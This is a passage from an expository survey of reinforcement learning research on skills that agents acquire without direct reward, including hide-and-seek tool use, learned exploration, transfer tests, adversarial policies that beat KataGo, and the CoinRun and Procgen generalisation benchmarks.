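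How impressive the tool use is depends partly on what the designers supplied. Because of the grab and lock actions, agents did not have to learn to grip a box, hold it or wedge it firmly in a gap. The rule about unlocking also made forts secure. The agents still had to discover which objects to move, where to put them and when to lock them. That is a real discovery, but a smaller one than an animal or a robot with hands would have to make. The designers also put the ramps and lockable boxes in the arena. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* states that, in general, an autocurriculum can produce only strategies that the environment allows and the agents can learn.

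### The importance of scale and variety

The later stages took a great deal of training. In the standard setup, a network with 1.6 million parameters needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence. That is nearly 32 billion steps of play, which took 34 hours on OpenAI's computers. (The figure of 110 million in the table presumably comes from a different run.)

Batch size mattered too. A batch is the experience the algorithm uses for one round of updates, measured here in short stretches of play. With batches of 32,000 or more, the number of episodes the agents needed to reach ramp defence changed little, though larger batches took less time. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached it in the episodes allowed. Baker and colleagues did not establish why, but Bansal and colleagues, who also relied on very large batches, say large batches likely help because averaging over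 more games makes each update less noisy and because more games contain more chance discoveries.

This result makes it harder to show that narrow training does *not* produce a skill. A laboratory that could afford only the smaller batches would have found no ramp defence, even with the same game and reward.

Variety also mattered. In the standard game, the numbers of players and objects, the layout of the rooms and the starting positions change from one episode to the next. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variation, the agents went through fewer stages. In some versions, hiders used tools in simpler ways, running away with boxes as shields instead of building forts. This fits the earlier argument about variety and shortcuts, and it means that competition alone was not enough to produce the full sequence.

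### Whether the skills carried over

For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained other agents with intrinsic motivation, here a reward for reaching states the agent had rarely visited. Some earned it only for moving boxes to new positions, and others for novelty in everything they could observe. Neither group did anything resembling fort building. According to OpenAI, these agents moved objects around without apparent direction, and their interactions with objects became less meaningful as the range of possible states grew.

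The comparison shows that giving agents a reason to touch boxes is not enough to produce forts. It is weaker evidence about the effect of competition itself, because an agent that nobody is looking for has no use for a fort. A stricter control would keep the game and its reward but put the hiders up against seekers that had stopped learning. The judgement that one group's behaviour was more meaningful was also made by eye.

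To measure transfer directly, Baker and colleagues designed five tests with the same actions, senses and kinds of objects as the game. They compared agents already trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained to seek novelty and networks starting from random parameters, training all three on the tests.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty training |
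| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slight advantage |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that it has to discover | Slight advantage |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slight advantage |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from random parameters, reached slightly later |

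The most surprising result is that spending most of their training building shelters for themselves did not help the agents learn to build one around a cylinder. OpenAI concluded that the agents could place objects precisely, but that a little extra training was not enough for them to use this skill in another setting.

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were hard to adapt because they were entangled with the rest of what the agents did in the game. They suspect that the three modest advantages came from reusing the network's representation of the scene, such as where the boxes and walls are. Doing better on the other two tests would have required reusing the skills themselves, which is harder.

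The testing method may have contributed to this result. Before the extra training, the researchers replaced the final layer of each network, which turns its internal activity into actions. An agent that knew how to build a shelter therefore had to relearn part of how to act on that knowledge. The skill carried over poorly under these conditions, but the tests do not show what the original agents would have done in a room with a cylinder. Without a new reward, though, those agents would have had no reason to protect it.

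So the hide-and-seek agents meet the first two requirements for a general unrewarded skill, partly meet the third and mostly fail the fourth. They acquired complex skills that nobody had rewarded, but those skills were specific to hide-and-seek.

### Wrestling and Capture the Flag

Two years earlier, Bansal and colleagues had obtained more encouraging transfer in a simpler setting. They trained simulated bodies with two or four legs to compete in sumo wrestling, penalty shootouts and races past a blocker. The winner usually received +1,000 and the loser −1,000. Without any specific reward for these moves, one runner learned to duck under a blocker's raised arm, and a kicker learned to move quickly from side to side to fool the goalkeeper.

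An agent that cannot yet stand will almost never win by accident, so the researchers first rewarded basic movements such as standing and walking. They phased this reward out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. When they kept it throughout training for comparison, the sumo wrestlers mostly stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, and they lost to wrestlers that were later rewarded only for winning.

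For the transfer test, the researchers exposed a sumo wrestler to gusts of wind, with no opponent and no further training, and compared it with an agent trained alone to walk. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, and the walker lasted 179. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler had never experienced wind, so this is transfer without retraining, which Baker and colleagues did not test. It is near transfer, because a sumo wrestler already earns its reward partly by staying upright while something pushes it.

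Agents trained to play Capture the Flag show how far generality can extend within a single game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play it in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens, and every game used a new, randomly generated map.

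The agents learned nothing when they were rewarded only for winning the match. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward for thirteen kinds of event that score points in the game, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. A slower evolutionary process adjusted how much each event was worth by replacing weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Tagging opponents was thus a rewarded skill, but the agents also learned to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear and to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag, neither of which was rewarded. Following teammates became common in the middle of training and then mostly disappeared.

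The finished agents played well on maps they had never seen and with teammates they had never played with, including people. On average, a team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game than a team of two experienced human players. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of the games. Faster reactions and more accurate tagging partly explain these results, but the agents still won more often than people when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level.

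The random maps gave the agents a strong incentive to learn to navigate unfamiliar places. But Jaderberg and colleagues tested this ability only in Capture the Flag, so their results do not show whether the agents could use it in other tasks.

### Drone races and shared worlds

Skills learned in simulation often depend on the details of the simulator, as box surfing did. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of drones to race in simulation and then flew the same networks on real drones. A drone receives 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap in the lead, with small penalties for abrupt turns and crashes, although they describe the reward as being only for winning. Flying through gates is therefore rewarded, but no term rewards blocking an opponent, and none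 directly rewards speed.

Pasumarti and colleagues' experiment includes the kind of control that hide-and-seek lacked, a drone trained on the same reward without an opponent. On the harder of two tracks with obstacles, this drone did not complete any of its 50 three-lap runs. The drone trained in competition succeeded there and won an average of 91% of its simulated races across all tracks and opponents. The number of drones in training was the only difference, so the opponent must have contributed to this success. Pasumarti and colleagues think that competition made the drones try a wider range of behaviours.

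The drone also adjusted its flying to its rival. When the rival had crashed, the drone's top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second, and it passed the final gate at 5.4 instead of 8.3. In a real race, one drone took a wide line into a gate and forced the drone behind it into the frame.

The competitive drone lost less speed in the move from simulation to reality, and crashed less often, than a drone trained alone to make rapid progress along the course. It handled that move better than it handled an unfamiliar opponent. In three real races against a drone trained by another method, which flew badly and lost to everyone else, the competitive drone crashed every time, twice when it had a clear lead. Bansal and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their wrestlers, which became too accustomed to particular opponents.

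Agents that share a world can also come to use tools without competing. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), self-interested agents in a crafting game reached difficult achievements, such as placing a furnace, more often when they shared a world than when they played alone. They did so by using crafting tables that others had built, which let them skip steps, so a better score did not mean that each agent had become more skilled. A study that credits other agents with teaching a skill should therefore also test each agent alone.

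### Pretrained players

*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained model instead of randomly initialized networks. One hider and one seeker took turns in the arena, which they saw through generated first-person images, and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, each side reviewed its mistakes and added lessons to written notes for the next round. Hiders were building shelters with panels by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by the tenth (at most 50 games).

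Baker and colleagues' agents had needed 25 million and 100 million episodes. The report on *AgentGarten* presents the difference as a large gain in learning efficiency but warns against comparing the numbers directly, because the pretrained model already had general knowledge of objects and tools and had to learn how to apply it in this arena. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the requirement that the skill be absent beforehand, but it does suggest how much of the original agents' training went into discovering that ramps can be climbed.

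Competition can also improve a pretrained model's performance outside the game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game, rewarding only the outcome of each game. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on the poker game alone raised it to 43.4%, so most of the gain did not require several games. Imitating 25,000 expert games raised it only to 39.7%, and training against fixed opponents also worked less well than self-play.

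This appears to be much farther transfer than the hide-and-seek agents showed, since poker seems to have little in common with mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues found examples of habits that could help with both, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. But the model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before it played poker, and other Qwen models have improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from a different family that had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points from the same games.

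## Exploration and information gathering without a reward for either

A hider that builds a fort gains reward from it as soon as the seekers start looking. Exploration is harder to explain by the reward it earns, because an agent that tries something unfamiliar often gives up reward and gets only information in return. Even so, an agent that only maximises reward should sometimes explore, and a small example shows when.

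### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers. The first always pays 0.6. The second either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. If the agent has only one pull, it should choose the first lever, because 0.6 is more than the second lever's expected payoff of 0.5.

If it has ten pulls, it should try the unknown lever first. If that lever pays 1, the agent stays with it and collects 10. If it pays 0, the agent switches and collects 0.6 on each of the nine remaining pulls, or 5.4 in all. The average is

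$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5.4 = 7.7$$

Pulling the known lever ten times yields 6. On average, the experiment loses 0.1 at the first pull and gains 0.2 at each later one, so it is worthwhile even with only two pulls.

This advantage disappears if the agent has no memory. An agent that forgets each result has to follow the same rule at every pull, and the best such rule is to use the known lever and collect 6. Information is also useless if it goes out of date. If the unknown lever were reset at random before every pull, the first result would not help predict the second. Finally, the agent has to give later rewards enough weight. With a discount factor below about one third, the later gains would not make up for the initial loss of 0.1.

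The agent is not rewarded for gathering information, so exploration here is an instrumental skill, like fetching a key. The calculation shows only that the best strategy includes exploration, not that training will find that strategy.

### How a network can learn to explore

If a network trains on a single pair of levers, it will end up with a habit of pulling the better one. It has no reason to learn how to investigate levers in general. Meta-reinforcement learning gives it one by training it on many related tasks:

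1. The training program draws a task, such as a pair of levers with hidden payouts.
2. The network attempts the task several times. It receives the result of each action as an input, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next.
3. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward over all the attempts.
4. The program clears the memory, draws another task and starts again.

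If developers freeze the parameters after training, the network still adapts to a new pair of levers. The result of the first pull changes the network's activations, which determine the second pull. Slow learning in the parameters has produced a second, faster learning procedure in the activations.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced this form of the method. Both used recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from each step to the next. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the learned procedures performed competitively with classical exploration methods on lever problems and also worked for visual maze navigation, where the classical methods do not apply. In one set of experiments where the levers' payouts were linked, the network learned to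 make a single pull that earned nothing but revealed the best lever, and to use that lever from then on.

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues applied the method to simple experiments on cause and effect. Each episode used a new causal network of five variables, one of them hidden. The agent could first set variables to chosen values and watch how the others responded. Only its answer to a final question, about the effects of a new intervention, could earn a reward. The agent learned to choose informative interventions, although no term of the reward measured how informative they were.

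DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), did something similar at a much larger scale. It trained on XLand, a vast set of tasks in simulated 3D worlds, where it often had to discover hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. It had several trials at each task and kept its memory between them, while the world reset. On tasks it had never seen, the trained agent tested combinations of objects in early trials and used what it found in later ones, adapting about as quickly as people did. Training also relied on a large memory and an automatic curriculum that picked tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

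In all these cases, the designers did not reward exploration itself but arranged the training so that exploring would lead to more reward. They hid something useful, kept it fixed for a while and added up the rewards over the whole period.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested which parts of this arrangement matter. They expected exploration to require recurring structure in the environment, memory, and training that credits actions for much later rewards, all present in the two-lever example. Their agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model that they trained further to estimate the value of each action. It always took the action with the highest estimate and received no bonus for exploring.

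In one task, the agent chose among three levers, each with its own hidden probability of paying out. In the other, it crossed a small grid with holes in it and earned more for reaching the goal in fewer steps. The task stayed the same for a random number of episodes and then changed. The scores below run from 0, the average for random actions, to 1, the score of a player that knows the task in advance. Thompson sampling, one of the classical methods, draws a plausible payout for each lever at random and pulls the lever with the highest draw.

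| Average number of episodes before the task changes | Trained agent, levers | Thompson sampling, levers | Trained agent, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

Shrinking the memory had a similar effect. With the levers, the score stayed above 0.5 until the agent could see only its last 32 tokens, and then it fell to −0.05. On the grid, where episodes are longer, cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

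Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without recurring structure or memory, but their scores support this only indirectly. When the task changes after every episode, information has no later use, so an agent that explored would score no better than one that did not. An agent with a short memory may likewise explore and then forget what it found. The agent's behaviour on the grid is more direct evidence. It visited many squares in the first few episodes and later concentrated on routes to the goal, though in some runs it never found the goal or kept walking into walls.

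When Rentschler and Roberts removed credit for later episodes, the agent still scored about as well as before on the lever task, but its score on the grid fell from 0.67 to 0.41. In the lever task, its choices were close to random at first and became more predictable with experience, which suggests that it was still exploring. They propose that this happened because the network's estimates vary with the details of what it has just seen, much like random draws from the range of plausible payouts. In the example with two levers, an agent that considers only the next pull should never try the unknown lever, because its expected payout is 0.5 and the other lever's is 0.6. But if the agent's estimate for the unknown lever is sometimes close to 1 and sometimes close to 0, it will try that lever about half of the time. The resemblance to Thompson sampling would then be an accident of how the network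 makes estimates. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established this mechanism in theory.

Their design also made learning easier in one respect. The network learned from records of random actions, which already contained a wide range of attempts, so the agent did not have to explore to learn that exploring is useful.

### Language agents with several attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the agent collected its own experience. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-4B on games and simulated online shopping. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, each attempt stood alone. Under their method, the model had up to three attempts at the same task, and after each failure it wrote a reflection that it could read during the next attempt. The return for an action at time $t$ of attempt $n$ was

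$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the ordinary return within the attempt, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is a discount factor that applies between attempts. It is usually set to 0.6, so an action in the first attempt gets credit for 60% of the return from the second and 36% of the return from the third. A failed first attempt can therefore be worth making if it reveals something useful for later attempts.

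Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update. The table shows the percentage of tasks the models solved, with the strongest ordinary method for comparison.

| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | Training across attempts, first attempt | Training across attempts, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
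| Online shopping | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |

In Minesweeper and shopping, where the model cannot see everything at the start, training across attempts made its first attempt worse and its final result much better. An agent that gives up some early reward for information would show this pattern. The whole Sokoban board is visible from the start, so the gain there must come from something else, such as avoiding a plan that has already failed.

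The benefit extended to related tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of household chore in a text-based world and tested them on two others. On chores that involved cooling an object, the model trained across attempts succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training and 42.8% with prompting alone. On chores that involved placing two objects, the success rates were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. This is near transfer, but the comparison with ordinary training makes it fairly convincing.

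It is less clear that the training created the habit of exploring. The untrained model produced the most varied attempts, though it rarely succeeded. Ordinary training removed much of this variety, and training across attempts preserved more of it. Training across attempts may therefore have preserved at least part of the exploration that the paper's title describes it as inducing. The model did learn to make better use of its failures, since the reward from the next attempt also trained its written reflections.

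### Exploration towards a single goal

An agent can also explore effectively without practising on many tasks. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one example of the state it should reach, such as a peg inside a hole. It received no demonstrations, no easier goals and no reward for getting closer. They tested three arm tasks and a spiral maze. Random actions never solved any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes, or the maze in 400,000.

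On average, their agent first put a lid on a box after 3,197 trials, moved a block between bins after 9,329, inserted the peg after 15,895 and reached the goal in the maze after 11,724. Long before that, the arm had learned to move its hand to different places, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping the lid over. The agent explored less once it could reach the goal reliably. Agents that practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people did worse.

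Despite the phrase "without rewards" in the paper's title, the agent did have an objective, which was to maximise its chance of being in the goal state. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach note that with a finite number of distinct states, this is equivalent to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The objective is narrow and has no term for exploring or handling objects, so the case passes the first test. It also passes the second, because the networks had no earlier training.

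The algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning, learns one list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, for each action in a state, and another, $\psi(s')$, for each state that might follow. Training makes the product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$ large for states that did follow and small for states picked from elsewhere in the agent's experience. The agent then favours actions whose list has a large product with the goal's list. When the researchers replaced this product with a single network that took in the state, action and goal together, the agent no longer explored effectively, and they could not explain why.

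*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains this exploration. The agent behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting states whose learned representations resemble the goal's. At first, nearly all states' representations resemble the goal's because the network has not yet learned to tell them apart. When the agent goes somewhere and does not find the goal, training makes the representations of states along that path less similar to the goal's, so the agent favors places it has not visited. Once it finds the goal, training makes the representations along the successful path more similar to the goal's, and the agent keeps returning.

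To test this account, Bastankhah and colleagues altered the lists directly. When they gave one patch of a four-room maze the same list as the goal, the agent detoured to that patch even when it could already reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's list, the agent avoided that room. They also reproduced the pattern of exploration in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle using a table of lists instead of a neural network. When they replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about a hundred times as much experience.

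This exploration comes from the learning algorithm, which in effect treats every place as promising until the agent has been there. Bastankhah and colleagues compare it with R-MAX, an older method that starts by assuming the maximum reward everywhere. The networks of Wang and Duan had learned a way to investigate new tasks that they could use after their parameters stopped changing, whereas the single-goal agent explores because its parameters are still changing. The agent can keep its skill at grasping pegs after training, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it would keep exploring.

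### Agents that are paid to explore

Designers often reward exploration explicitly, as Baker and colleagues did with the novelty-seeking agents they compared with their hide-and-seek players. Such an agent may behave much like one that explores to earn some other reward, but the two should behave differently once exploring can no longer increase that other reward. An agent that explores to find the better of two levers should stop once it has identified it, while an agent with a lasting reward for novelty will move on to something else.

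Another reward of this kind pays an agent for keeping its options open. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, used empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. They define the empowerment of a state $s_0$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{\pi} I(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s_0)$$

$Z$ is the agent's choice of skill, $S_+$ is a state it later reaches, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, measured in bits. An agent that can choose among eight equally likely skills leading to eight different outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits. If it is trapped and all eight leave it in the same place, its empowerment is zero. One network learned skills that led to different outcomes, and a second learned to reach states from which those skills gave the most control.

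In Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, the agent unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements in each run after a billion steps of training. The best earlier method based on intrinsic motivation had reached about 5.5 after the same number of steps. The agent gathered materials, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It also fought or avoided enemies, and early in training it learned to wall itself in with plants and tables.

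Ji and colleagues call these behaviours emergent, and the reward has no term for any of them. But in Crafter they measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. This rewarded the agent for control over what it carried, which is close to rewarding it for gathering materials and making tools. Staying alive and building shelters are better examples of instrumental skills, because the agent has to be alive to control anything.

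For comparison, another agent received a reward of 1 for every step it survived. It learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting, even though tools might have helped it. This is evidence against a strong version of the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which holds that a rich world should produce much the same abilities whatever the reward. But one experiment with one training budget cannot refute it, because the skills might have appeared later in training, as box surfing did in hide-and-seek.

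### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT reported what agents did when they had no task. They placed 13 copies of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for 30 hours. Each agent could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw objects. The researchers restored each island every hour, and the agents kept only their own text files. The model's parameters never changed.

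The agents climbed hills, stacked blocks, laid out pictures and tested the physics of the island. Six discovered that a block flies much higher when an agent throws it mid-jump, which the designers had not known their simulator allowed. The researchers then gave every agent one hour for each of four set tasks and compared the results with those of 13 copies that had never been on the island. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest peak, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

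These gains came from the text files. One agent had recorded that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. The notes could also do harm. One agent wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never stepped onto a raised platform.

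The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored, which is close to asking for exploration. But five more agents, given a shorter general prompt without this description, took up a similar range of activities. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did much less, even with the description. The tendency to explore therefore seems to depend heavily on the model. It came from earlier training on text and rewards, which the study did not examine, so we cannot tell from the study whether exploring was ever rewarded. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, was impressed but saw too little evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour.

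The comparison with newcomers shows that time on the island helped. No group spent the 30 hours practising a set task, so the comparison can't show whether freely chosen activity was a better use of the time.

### When exploration comes free and when it fails to appear

An agent can learn to explore without being rewarded for exploring if its discoveries stay useful, it can remember them, and training credits the exploration for the reward that comes later. Even when all three conditions hold, the agent may never learn to explore.

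The two levers show why. Suppose a network partway through training sometimes tries the unknown lever but has not yet learned to use the result, so it goes back to the known lever either way. It collects an average of 0.5 + 5.4 = 5.9, which is less than the 6 it would get by never exploring. Training therefore discourages exploring, but if the network stops exploring, it has no results to learn to use. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading meta-reinforcement learning methods got stuck this way when exploring meant giving up early reward.

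The problem is smaller when early exploration doesn't sacrifice reward. In the task with three levers, all were equally unknown at the start, so the agent gave up nothing by trying any one of them first. An agent rewarded only for reaching the exit of a maze also loses nothing by looking around until it has found a way out. When exploration does reduce reward, one remedy is to give exploration its own objective, as Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues did. Their agent learned to seek information relevant to the task, but it was rewarded for doing so.

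Mistakes also do little harm in most of these experiments, because the world resets after each attempt. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that have one uninterrupted lifetime, in which the consequences of a mistake can be permanent. Such agents may do best to explore less. If the first pull of the unknown lever had more than about a 22% chance of ending the game with nothing, an agent with ten pulls would do better never to try it.

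## How the variety of training tasks affects what carries over

Agents that learn to explore have usually trained on tasks that keep changing. An agent trained from scratch on one unchanging game can learn skills so specific that they fail when an object is moved by a few pixels.

### Breakout with small changes

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) used A3C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents on the game. They then rearranged the game without changing how objects move or what earns points, and tested the agents without further training. For comparison, they also tested a schema network, which learns rules of cause and effect from a smaller version of the game and uses them to plan.

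| Change to the game | A3C, images only | A3C, images and object labels | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks reappear in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The schema network scored 36.33 on the ordinary game, so most of the changes barely affected its score. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the ordinary game, so the table can't show how much the changes lowered it. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, which is very little for this kind of algorithm.

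Another of their tests avoids the second problem. Hitting a brick in one of two colours lost a point, and hitting one in any of six other colours earned a point. Both systems trained until they stopped improving. The bad bricks were scattered at random during training but filled one half of the wall in the test. The schema network aimed for the other half, while A3C showed no preference for it.

The schema network succeeded by planning with an accurate world model. Its designers supplied the planning procedure and trained the network to predict the game rather than to earn points. Its success shows how much general knowledge of Breakout would help an agent, but it isn't evidence that rewarding an agent for points produces that knowledge.

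### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Longer and more competitive training does not necessarily solve the problem. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and beats human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

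This opponent plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It defeats KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a threat KataGo fails to recognize. Human experts have learned this strategy and can use it unaided to beat KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists several other programs that are vulnerable to it, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

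KataGo beats professionals at Go, and its training included predicting which player owns each point on the board. What it learned about whether a group of stones is safe works on the groups that strong players normally build, but fails on groups that form a ring, which a novice can learn to defend after a short explanation.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

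- KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original opponent, but after further training that opponent won up to 92% of games. An updated KataGo from May 2024 lost 56% of games to another ring-building opponent, even with a very large search.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games at a moderate search setting, again by attacking a ring.
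- They trained a new program with a transformer, a different type of neural network. Ring attacks beat it too.

To a person, the rings in these attacks look like minor variations on one idea, but the networks learned to handle the variations they had met without learning the idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same habits gives a program little reason to try unusual positions. KataGo's public training run has collected more than 106 million games, so even an enormous amount of practice can lack the variety needed to defend against these attacks. The run switched to transformers in August 2026, but the results of the third repair give little reason to expect that this alone will remove the weakness.

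In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used an automated search to find situations that a leading football-playing agent handled badly, so the problem is not limited to Go.

### Measuring the effect of variety

These failures show that the training lacked variety, but not how much would have been enough. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, a simple platform game they wrote for the purpose. The agent starts at the left end of a level and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills the agent. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited.

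The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new level every time. They tested all the agents on unseen levels from the same generator. The generalisation gap is the difference between success on training levels and on unseen ones. The table shows the percentage of levels completed for two network designs, the second deeper than the first.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
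|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 percentage points. With 4,000, the gap was 12 points for the small network and 2 for the deeper one. Every agent trained for the same 256 million steps, so an agent with more levels practised each of them less. The improvement on new levels must therefore come from variety, not extra practice.

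Even the agents trained on 100 levels completed two thirds of the new ones. They had learned more than a list of button presses, though some levels are easy and the researchers did not report how an untrained agent would do.

CoinRun mostly requires running and jumping, so their second game, RandomMazes, tests unrewarded skills more directly. The agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it and earns a reward only for reaching the goal, so in a large maze it has to search and remember where it has been. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap fell below one percentage point only with 64,000 training mazes, and with 128,000 the agents solved 99% of both. These agents started from random parameters and were never rewarded for searching itself, and agents trained with the same reward on fewer mazes were much worse at it.

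In a third game, with coins scattered over many platforms, more variety eventually raised scores on the training levels too. The average was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 15.2 with 409,600. The agents may have been able to memorise 100 levels but not 1,600, and may have learned general skills from the largest set that worked better than memory. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a large set contains levels of many difficulties, so the easy ones can prepare an agent for the hard ones.

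Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to 16 games, the Procgen Benchmark. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap, and larger networks generalised better. Researchers usually train on 500 levels of the harder versions, or 200 of the easier ones. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), leading algorithms trained with that many levels leave a significant gap in all 16 games.

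In one Procgen experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order and had to complete each one to reach the next. In most games they progressed steadily during training and became good at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In all these tests, agents played the same Procgen game they had trained on, so the results concern near transfer.

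### Varying the goals as well

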